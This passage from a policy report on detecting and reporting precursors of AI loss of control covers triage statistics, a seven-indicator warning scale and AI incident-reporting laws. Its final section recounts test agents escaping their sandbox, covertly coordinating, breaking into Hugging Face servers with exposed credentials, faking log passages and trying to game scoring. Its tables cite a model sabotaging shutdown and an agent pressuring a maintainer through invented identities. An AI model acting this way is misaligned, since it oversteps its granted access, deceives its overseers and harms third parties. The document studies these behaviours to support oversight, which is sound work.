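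Better sensitivity would hardly help, because a system that caught all 10 precursors would still have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 8%. For half the flagged reports to be real precursors, the system could wrongly flag only about one routine report in 11,000.

Suppose the number of routine reports doubles while the number of precursors stays at 10. The system flags the same 9 precursors and about 2,000 other reports, so precision halves to 0.45%. The system's detection and false-alarm rates haven't changed, but investigators have about twice as many reports to read.

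People who test a detector on a convenient set of examples can easily miss this. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector for failed runs by AI agents. In its test set, 144 of the 165 runs were failures, and 97% to 99% of the detector's flags were correct. At one setting it caught 63% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of good runs. At that setting, 25% of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be correct if 1% failed. At one failure in 10,000 runs, the base rate in the example above, about 0.06% would be correct.

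The same omission occurs in other fields. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), major studies of the tools courts use to assess defendants before trial typically report how well a tool ranks people, but rarely report how many of its "high-risk" labels are correct.

### Adding a second screen

A second system could check everything the first one flagged. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first system's, it keeps about 8 of the 9 precursors and only 10 of the 1,000 false alarms. Investigators then have about 18 reports to read, 45% of which are true precursors. However, the two systems together miss about two precursors a year instead of one.

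The gain from a second screen depends almost entirely on whether its errors are independent of the first one's. Two language models reading the same news story may well make the same mistake, for example if the reporter wrongly described a software error as an agent defying its user. The table shows the effect of the second screen repeating some of the first one's false alarms.

| Share of the first screen's false alarms that the second repeats | True precursors left | False alarms left | Precision |
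|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| 10% | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 8.1 | 500 | 1.6% |
| All, and it makes the same misses | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Even if the second screen repeats just one false alarm in ten, most of the benefit is gone.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues gained nothing from averaging two models' scores, perhaps because the models made the same mistakes, or perhaps because the second model was less accurate. A second screen is more likely to be independent of the first if it uses different evidence. For example, a developer's log of an agent's actions doesn't depend on how a user described them.

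### Setting the cut-off by the number of investigators

In the example, the organisation would have 1,009 flagged reports to investigate each year. Suppose it has one investigator, who needs a day per case to contact the user, obtain the logs and reach a view. The investigator can then handle 220 cases a year and, picking them at random, will find about 2 of the 9 precursors.

A stricter cut-off would produce fewer false alarms for each true warning, even though it lowers the system's sensitivity. If 6 of the 9 precursors are among the 220 highest-scoring reports, reading the other 789 would uncover only three more and take 263 working days for each. Whether that is worth the time depends on how much harm a missed precursor could lead to, which the score doesn't measure.

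*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing the cut-off based on how many alerts a team can handle. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a similar option for drug safety, in which reviewers rank possible side effects and examine a fixed number from the top.

Cybersecurity teams can receive far more alerts than they have staff to read. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) studied four years of network alerts at an Illinois supercomputing centre that had a security team of nine. The monitoring software raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only about 0.01% of them were connected to a successful attack, the same base rate as in the example. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the software correctly detected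 something that had a legitimate explanation. An AI equivalent would be an accurate report that an agent had deleted a database, when the owner had told it to.

Analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert, according to *SherAgent* (2026). At that speed, nine people working eight hours each could investigate 216 to 432 alerts a day, less than 2% of the total even on a quiet day. Software at the Illinois centre blocks some suspicious traffic automatically, but most security teams still have to leave many alerts unread.

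In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe how overloaded analysts switch off whole categories of alert, skim by severity and rely too much on the severity scores their tools provide. Skimming AI incident reports by severity would miss any precursor that did no harm.

It is less clear that false alarms make people worse at judging the alerts they do read. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers at an American university judged 50 simulated alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other. The second group took about 40% longer, and a median of 33% of the alarms it escalated were real, compared with 80% in the first group.

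Bayes' rule alone would produce most of that fall in precision. The first group seems to have escalated about a fifth of its false alarms. If the second group had done the same with its 43 false alarms and caught six of its seven real ones, its precision would have been about 41%. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real alarms they caught. But the experiment lasted only an hour, and the researchers cite an earlier study of phishing emails which found that people missed more attacks when 99% of alarms were false, the same proportion as in the 1,009 flagged reports.

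Drug regulators avoid some of the problem by looking for patterns instead of investigating every report. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the agency's database received 1,765,581 reports of suspected side effects from medicines in 2025. Agency staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals, meaning possible links between a medicine and a reaction. The EU's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 from the agency and 27 from member states, and 26 of the 60 led to new product information. About one in 36 of the potential signals that agency staff reviewed therefore reached the committee, although some may have been confirmed in a different year.

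A signal must have at least three cases and a risk estimate of 2 or higher to count as relevant in the European database. A similar rule could pick out a fault that recurs across many users of one AI product, such as forged approvals. It would discard an event that happened only once, such as the agent's attack on the matplotlib maintainer.

### The precursors that nobody flagged

The 90% sensitivity in the example is an assumption. Measuring it would require a list of true precursors that did not come from the triage system. The Illinois centre had such a list for cyberattacks, because its staff wrote a forensic report on each successful one. Eleven attacks succeeded during the period of the alert data, and Yang and colleagues found that the network alerts could not have detected four of them. The alerts' sensitivity was therefore 7 out of 11, or 64%, but with so few attacks the true figure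 could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%.

Nobody can draw up this list for loss of control, because no such catastrophe has occurred. Searching old reports after a disaster would not give a fair list either, because of the hindsight that Wohlstetter described in the case of Pearl Harbor. Suppose 200 reports in a year describe an agent using a password that nobody gave it, and one of those agents later causes a disaster. The investigators will find that agent's report and see a clear warning in it. But the reviewer who read it at the time had 199 others with the same warning, so the chance that this one would lead to a disaster looked like 1 in 200 at most.

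A good warning can also look like a false alarm. If a developer repairs a fault because a reviewer flagged it, and no disaster follows, someone who checks the flags against later disasters will count that flag as a mistake. Reviewers should therefore grade each report against the written sequence of steps before anyone knows what happened next. An investigator could then compare the grades of reports that preceded a disaster with those of the rest.

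Even drug safety researchers, who can check a suspected side effect against patients' records, often don't. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for follow-up studies of 56 suspected new reactions published from report data. They found no detailed test of any of these reactions, so nobody knows how many were false alarms.

### What zero cases can prove

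None of the 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found received the top score of 9. The rule of three gives an upper limit on how common such incidents could be. If a share p of all incidents deserved a 9, the chance of finding none among n independent incidents would be (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. For 698 incidents, the limit is 3 ÷ 698, or about 0.43%.

That figure is less reassuring than it seems. The study found 319 incidents in its last 32 days, and 0.43% of 319 is 1.4, so the result is compatible with more than one top-scoring case a month at that pace.

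The limit also applies only to incidents that users notice and post on X. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. *Missing data as data* similarly notes that no reports of burglary from 99% of a population would be much stronger evidence that burglaries are rare than no reports from 10%. If well-hidden cases were ten times less likely to appear on X than ordinary incidents, the upper limit on their share of all incidents would rise to about 4%.

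The rule of three also shows that a small test reveals little about false alarms. The Centre's scoring model kept 895 of the 183,420 posts that passed the first screen. If it wrongly kept 0.3% of the irrelevant posts, about 550 of the 895 would be false alarms. The researchers tested the model on 52 posts. If 26 of those were irrelevant and the model rejected them all, the rule would still allow a false-alarm rate of about 11%. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 irrelevant posts with no mistakes. The researchers reviewed the highest-scoring incidents by hand, so the doubt applies mostly to the 516 that scored 5.

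Spot checks of unflagged reports have the same weakness. In the example, the system missed one precursor among about 99,000 unflagged reports. A reviewer who reads 1,000 unflagged reports at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If the reviewer finds nothing, then by the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of the unflagged reports, or about 300, could still be precursors. The system's sensitivity could then be anything from about 3% to 100%.

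### How long a doubling takes to detect

A sudden rise in precursors might itself be a warning, but trends in rare events take a long time to detect. If a kind of event happens once a year on average, a year with two does not show that the rate has doubled, because about 26% of years would have two or more by chance.

To detect a doubling in an event's rate by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real change), analysts need to watch for about as long as nine events took at the old rate. For an event that happened once a year, that is nine years. The Centre found 30 incidents that scored 7 or 8 in five months, so it could detect a doubling of those in about six or seven weeks. Only one of them scored 8, and if that reflects the normal rate, a doubling would take nearly four years to detect.

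These times assume that analysts know the normal rate from a long record. If they have to estimate it from an earlier period of the same length, they need about 18 expected events in that period, and the wait doubles. The times also assume that nothing else changes, which is unrealistic for AI. Developers released at least nine major models during the Centre's five-month study. By the time a rise in the most serious cases became statistically clear, people would have stopped using most of the systems that caused it.

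Investigators therefore cannot wait for a trend in the most serious events. They have to act on single cases, or track milder behaviour that happens often enough to show a trend and hope that it has the same causes.

### When more reports help

More reports help when they describe something new. Signal detection methods in medicine rely heavily on counts, but the first warnings about new products often come from individual cases. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, written from the industry's perspective, reviews 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were new. All the safety signals that the EU's committee identified that year came from traditional monitoring, mainly individual reports. Some, including a rare clotting disorder, were not on the companies' lists of conditions to watch. Companies also compared the number of reported cases of each condition with the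 number they would expect without a vaccine. Some of these ratios were high, but none of those led to a confirmed side effect.

Independent confirmation also helps, and it can make up for a very low base rate. A flagged report in the example has odds of 9 to 1,000 of being a true precursor. Suppose a stranger using the same model later reports the same behaviour. If that happens for 30% of true precursors but only 0.3% of false alarms, the second report multiplies the odds by 100. They become 900 to 1,000, a probability of 47%. A hundred people sharing the first user's screenshot would not raise the odds, because their posts all rely on the same evidence.

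Collecting more reports produces more false alarms for each true warning when the added reports are routine but look like precursors. In drug safety, *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* finds that precision falls over a medicine's life, partly because reports become more numerous and varied, which makes real signals harder to distinguish.

For AI, the number of added false alarms depends on which routine reports increase. Suppose that 90,000 of the 100,000 reports are about fraud and faked images, and that the system wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them as a precursor. Another 9,990 are about ordinary errors by AI agents, and it wrongly flags one in ten of those. Together they produce about 1,008 false alarms, nearly the same as before. Doubling the fraud reports would add 9 false alarms, while doubling the reports of agent errors would add 999.

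The surge in deepfake scams may therefore do little harm to the search for precursors, if a quick first screen can recognise them. The growing number of reports of coding agents deleting the wrong files is a bigger problem, because a reviewer often needs the logs to tell whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or defied them. After the first few independent reports of the same fault in the same product, it makes sense to count new ones without investigating each, unless the agent also did something not in the earlier reports, such as hiding the deletion.

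## When a report triggers an alarm or a legal duty

After a reviewer identifies a true precursor, the report still has to reach someone who can act on it. Escalation rules determine which reports do. Like a scoring model, these rules can miss true precursors or pass on too many routine cases. Some are voluntary warning scales for companies or governments, while others are laws that require AI developers to notify an authority.

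### Seven signs of losing control

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapts its warning scale from a military intelligence method called indications and warning. American analysts developed the method after the Second World War to spot preparations for an attack, such as missile deployments. An indicator is something analysts decide in advance to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. Choosing the indicators beforehand gives some protection against hindsight, because nobody can pick them after a disaster to fit what happened.

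The scheme has seven indicators. The table's examples of self-preserving behaviour, goal misgeneralisation and drift come from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The other examples are incidents from 2026.

| Indicator | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues a misaligned goal while appearing to comply | An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email in secret |
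| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or manipulates its operators | An agent publicly attacked the volunteer who had rejected its code |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by misstating or omitting facts | An OpenAI model presented invented figures as real data |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Resists shutdown, correction or replacement | In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs |
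| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Takes access or resources that nobody granted | The model with the invented figures had used an exposed API key |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation | An agent trained on game levels with a coin at the right-hand end ran past coins placed elsewhere |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its alignment over repeated deployments | Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found that ChatGPT's behaviour changed over time |

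Several indicators overlap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count the concealment of errors as self-preserving behaviour, but an agent that hides a mistake from its user is also deceiving that user. One lie can therefore count as two indicators, and the higher warning levels depend partly on how many indicators appear together.

The goal misgeneralisation category is also very broad. It includes AI coding assistants that write insecure software, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an analysis that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Insecure code is a real problem, but a warning system for loss of control that counts it will sound constantly.

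### One summer's incidents on the scale

The levels run from 0 to 5. In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on which level the world had reached. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published in August, gives a rating of Level 2 to three sets of incidents, all of which began in cybersecurity tests:

- OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.
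- Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations after a configuration error left the test environment connected to the internet. A software package that one model had published ran on 15 computers belonging to strangers.
- While Britain's AI Security Institute was testing AI agents, a Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

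The table condenses the definitions and compares them with these facts.

| Level | Condensed definition | Do the incidents fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere | No |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations | Arguably, since all three began in tests, but the agents reached real systems |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator | Yes, if three sets of incidents are "isolated" |
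| 3, high | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in one system, or growing frequency or sophistication | Yes |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms | Partly |
| 5, emergency | Control fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale | No, because people stopped the agents |

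The Institute chose Level 2 because the incidents had moved beyond testing and all involved unauthorised resource acquisition. But the incidents, as its own analysis describes them, meet all three tests for Level 3. Agents from two developers showed a similar pattern, and the Institute found both resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation in the Hugging Face case. It also noted that earlier OpenAI models had given up at the same sandbox obstacle, which suggests that capability is growing.

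The incidents might even qualify as Level 4. The Institute found three indicators in the British case: resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The fake identities look like strategic concealment, and running unwanted code on strangers' computers is arguably measurable harm. But the definition doesn't make clear whether meeting one of its conditions is enough, and the incidents were not widespread.

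Another of the Institute's tests, however, points against Level 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. In these cases they could, so Level 3 seems the best reading of the facts, and the Institute's rating looks too low by its own definitions.

Much of the disagreement comes from three words that the scheme does not define. Anthropic found its break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs, of which six were affected, or about one in 23,500. The problem was "isolated" by that rate, but it was also "multiple" because the six runs involved three models and three victims. Most of the other runs may have had no internet connection, in which case they are little evidence of how often a connected agent breaks in.

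"Widespread" needs a measure of exposure even more. The Loss of Control Observatory's 306 incidents in July 2026 would be very rare, about one in a million, if agents had completed 300 million tasks that month. If the only relevant tasks were 30,000 in which an agent held powerful credentials, the rate would be about one in 100. Both denominators are invented, and the scheme has no rule for which kind to use.

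*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) draws a firmer boundary between a "deviation" and "bounded" loss of control, based on an economic threshold that the US government uses to identify national-level events. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Analysts are more likely to agree on a sum of money than on what counts as "widespread". But a measure of economic damage would rank at the bottom an agent that hid its actions and broke nothing, as the MIT tracker does.

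Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also acknowledge that a dangerous system may already be in use at scale by Level 4, and that it may act faster than people can respond. They want organisations to prepare their responses before reaching a critical level, but the levels themselves prescribe no particular action, so nobody is obliged to act when an analyst declares Level 3.

### What the law requires developers to report

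According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the European Union (EU) required incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, and the Chinese rule concerned illegal content. California added its own requirement in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which applies to companies that develop frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

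Sidhu and colleagues quote the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
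- **Deception of the developer:** a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

Only the deception clause covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. A thief could copy the weights of a leading model without creating a duty to report, as long as nobody had been hurt. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explains that a catastrophic risk is one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also notes that late amendments narrowed some incident categories to events that actually result in harm.

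A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The California Legislature requires the report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A reviewer could learn from such a report that a model had deceived its developer, but not which safeguards the model got past.

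According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries might include a near miss that the incident rules don't cover, but the developer decides what to assess and how to summarise it.

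New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the effective date as 1 January 2027. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice.

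The EU has two reporting duties. Article 73 of its AI Act covers serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks emergency calls. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so this duty has little practical effect yet.

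Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets more precise deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must still meet the legal duty. The code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights, so it seems to cover some events that injure nobody.

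| Rule | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Who receives the report | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, except for deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |
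| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | National market surveillance authority | No, the first high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | Usually, with serious cybersecurity breaches as a likely exception | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Yes |

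### Three events under each law

Suppose an ambulance service uses a system built on a frontier model to rank emergency calls. The system puts a heart attack near the bottom of the list and the patient dies. In a second event, an agent breaks out of its sandbox during a test, and engineers stop it before it does any harm. In a third, a model doing ordinary programming work inside the company turns off a monitor and lies about it.

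| Event | California, and New York from January 2027 | EU, high-risk systems, once the rules apply | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's death | No | Yes | Yes, if the model has systemic risk and contributed to the death |
| The harmless breach of containment | No, unless the agent also deceived its developer and the catastrophic-risk test is met | No | Only if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach |
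| The deception during ordinary internal work | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No | No |

The patient's death is the worst of the three events for the person affected, but it provides little evidence about loss of control. California's law doesn't cover it because nobody stole the model's weights and the developer never lost control of the model. The EU's rules would cover the death but probably not the two events that look like precursors.

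California's law would not always cover the deception either. It excludes deception in a test that the company set up to provoke it. This exception is sensible, because a duty to report every successful attempt would discourage testers from trying to make models misbehave. Deception that emerges in ordinary work, as in the example, counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

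The developer makes that judgement first, and making it requires the probabilities that were missing from the event tree for loss of control. If a model lied about turning off one monitor, an honest engineer could conclude that this hardly raised the chance of a catastrophe, since other safeguards were still working. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in its catalogue, and a company could use the same reasoning to report none of them.

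These thresholds produce few false alarms, but they miss nearly all precursors. They work reasonably well for holding a company to account after someone has been hurt, but learning from earlier events would require a wider reporting duty.

### The case for reporting near misses

Calls for broader legal duties grew after the summer of 2026. California officials said that even the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

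*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, sets out the fullest case for reform. It argues that existing rules do not reliably ensure that companies report serious failures, that anyone independent investigates them, or that other developers learn from them, and it makes seven recommendations.

GovAI proposes two changes to what developers must report. Mandatory reporting would include near misses, and it would cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Together, these changes would require developers to report a breach of containment that caused no harm. They would also cover the period before release, where the MIT tracker places only 2% of its incidents.

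Three more of GovAI's proposals concern evidence. It wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent that took it, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Without such rules, a company could delete its logs before reporting an incident, which would limit the report's use. The three measures would supply details that the Agent Incident Registry left blank, such as what access an agent had and what happened when it met a safeguard.

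The remaining two are about what happens after a report. GovAI wants trials of safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reporting. It also wants developers to plan how they will fix a failure, with someone checking that they do, and to share the lessons across the industry. United Airlines did not share its 1974 warning about the approach to Dulles with the rest of its industry.

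The much earlier *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that frontier AI development is a "security-critical" sector, like nuclear power, aviation and some biological research, and that the law should require incident reports. But it covers only incidents after deployment. All the incidents that the Institute for Security and Technology rated in August happened during testing, so a rule limited to deployed systems might not have covered any of them.

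OpenAI has moved toward GovAI's position on one point. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to require monitoring of frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. By that it meant conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, as OpenAI's own agents had just done to Hugging Face. This category is narrower than GovAI's near misses, because an agent that disabled its developer's monitor would not necessarily threaten anyone else's data.

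### The case against, and some replies

Critics of a duty to report near misses can point to the number of reports. Axios reported tens of thousands of agent incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most with no known real-world harm. If companies sent a regulator 20,000 of these a year and each took one investigator a day, the regulator would need about 91 investigators working 220 days a year.

But nobody has to investigate every report. Spending ten minutes on a first reading of each of 20,000 reports would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people. One more investigator could then look into the 220 most worrying. NASA's analysts already screen more than 100,000 aviation reports a year this way, and the nuclear regulator's contractor uses a list of criteria to screen out about 85% of plants' reports.

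A legislator could also shorten the queue by listing reportable events, as the mining rules do. The list might include an agent leaving its authorised environment, using credentials that nobody gave it, disabling a monitor, or continuing after an order to stop. Developers could recognise most of these from their logs without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The list would still be partly guesswork and need regular revision.

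Self-incrimination is a harder problem, because a developer that reports a near miss may be providing evidence for a lawsuit against itself. After the attack on Hugging Face, a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, and California sued the company in November. The maximum penalty for violating SB 53 is $1 million, according to the National Law Review. For a large developer, the lawsuit that follows a candid report could cost far more than the fine for not reporting.

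Responses to this problem are usually modelled on aviation's limited immunity, and GovAI's safe harbour follows the same logic. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they report in good faith.

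Safe harbours can disadvantage people harmed by an incident. If a company could escape liability by reporting, it might report just to avoid a lawsuit. A narrower version would keep the report itself out of court but leave victims free to prove the same facts from other evidence. It would encourage reporting less strongly, and it would need a clear rule on whether logs that a company preserves for an investigation are also protected. GovAI's suggestion to pilot such arrangements seems right, because nobody yet knows how much protection AI companies would need before they reported candidly.

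A duty to report near misses could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Developers can report only what they find, so the developer with the best monitoring would send the most reports and might look the most dangerous. The remedy is to require monitoring as well, as OpenAI proposed, and to publish report counts only alongside some measure of use.

Companies also worry that a report could reveal how a model works or describe a weakness that attackers could exploit. California limits this risk by taking reports confidentially, and by law only staff who need to see reports on internal use can access them. A regulator needs the model's name, its permissions, what it did and which safeguards held, but would rarely need the training method or the weights. Some of the details it does need could still help an attacker until the developer repairs the fault.

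Developers can't learn from incident reports that only a regulator reads. One way around this is for companies to share information directly. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for frontier AI developers, separates formal incident reporting from voluntary information sharing, such as briefing officials on an emerging threat or early test results. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes an agreement under which developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but it found the details of how the agreement works in practice unclear.

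Supporters of voluntary reporting can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their agents' break-ins although California law did not require it. GovAI draws the opposite lesson, because the public depended on companies, victims and testers choosing to speak. Hugging Face had detected and disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI published its account, so that account is weak evidence that a company would report an incident nobody outside had noticed.

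More generally, lawmakers who act early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves people exposed to harm. Singer and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". It counts against a detailed statute but in favour of collecting near-miss reports, which would supply the missing evidence. A reporting duty is also easier to reverse than most rules on how to build a model.

On balance, the replies seem strong enough to justify a list of near misses that companies must report, with confidential handling and some protection for those who report them. The argument for requiring a report every time a model misbehaves is weaker. Most of the reports would describe ordinary lies and deleted files, and a company could hide the few important cases among them while still meeting the duty.

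### What authorities have done with the reports

There is little evidence on how well the existing duties work. Neither California nor the EU appears to have published the number of reports it has received from AI developers. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised summary each year, beginning on 1 January 2027. These summaries will cover only incidents that met the narrow threshold. A small number could mean that few such incidents happened, that developers did not recognise them, or that developers decided they did not meet the threshold.

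According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, but EU rules do not require an independent external investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. A company can therefore report an incident on time without helping other developers whose agents find the same kind of vulnerability. California's lawsuit cites 80 loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI, but it is unclear whether the state learned of any of them through its reporting system.

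Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through the California office's online portal. Such reports could help when a developer stays silent, but the people who file them will rarely know whether a model deceived its developer or what risk that created. Singer and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. The office's staff will face the same problem as the editors of the public databases, but with fewer reports and, if developers are candid, much better evidence.

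## What earlier reports showed before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The attack is the best test so far of whether precursors are visible before a serious failure. OpenAI kept records of what its agents did, and both OpenAI and outside investigators have published dated accounts. Other developers have since disclosed similar events from the months before the attack.

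### The attack and its investigators

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products have to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents found a way to leave one another messages in a shared internal software service. Some then got onto the internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of its production servers. They took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

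OpenAI did not notice at the time. When Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged agents breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. The next day, staff following up on the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published their own account on 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 3.5% of them took part.

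OpenAI says the agents attacked to find the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many had tasks that nobody could complete and were looking for a way to make failures pass as successes. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those. The agents also expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, but the investigators understand that OpenAI never built that check.

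The agents went through most of the simplified path to loss of control. They acquired access that nobody had granted, used it far beyond their task, and tried to conceal what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small faked passages, which recorded a different action from the one the agent had taken. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on, which is hard to reconcile with that finding unless the two describe different records. But OpenAI could still stop the agents once it knew, because they were running on its computers, even though they kept some files on an outside account.

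### Warnings inside OpenAI

The behaviour had begun two months earlier, during training. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the shared service and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began adding their own. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet, helped in part by what they had read there.

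Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists both among several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

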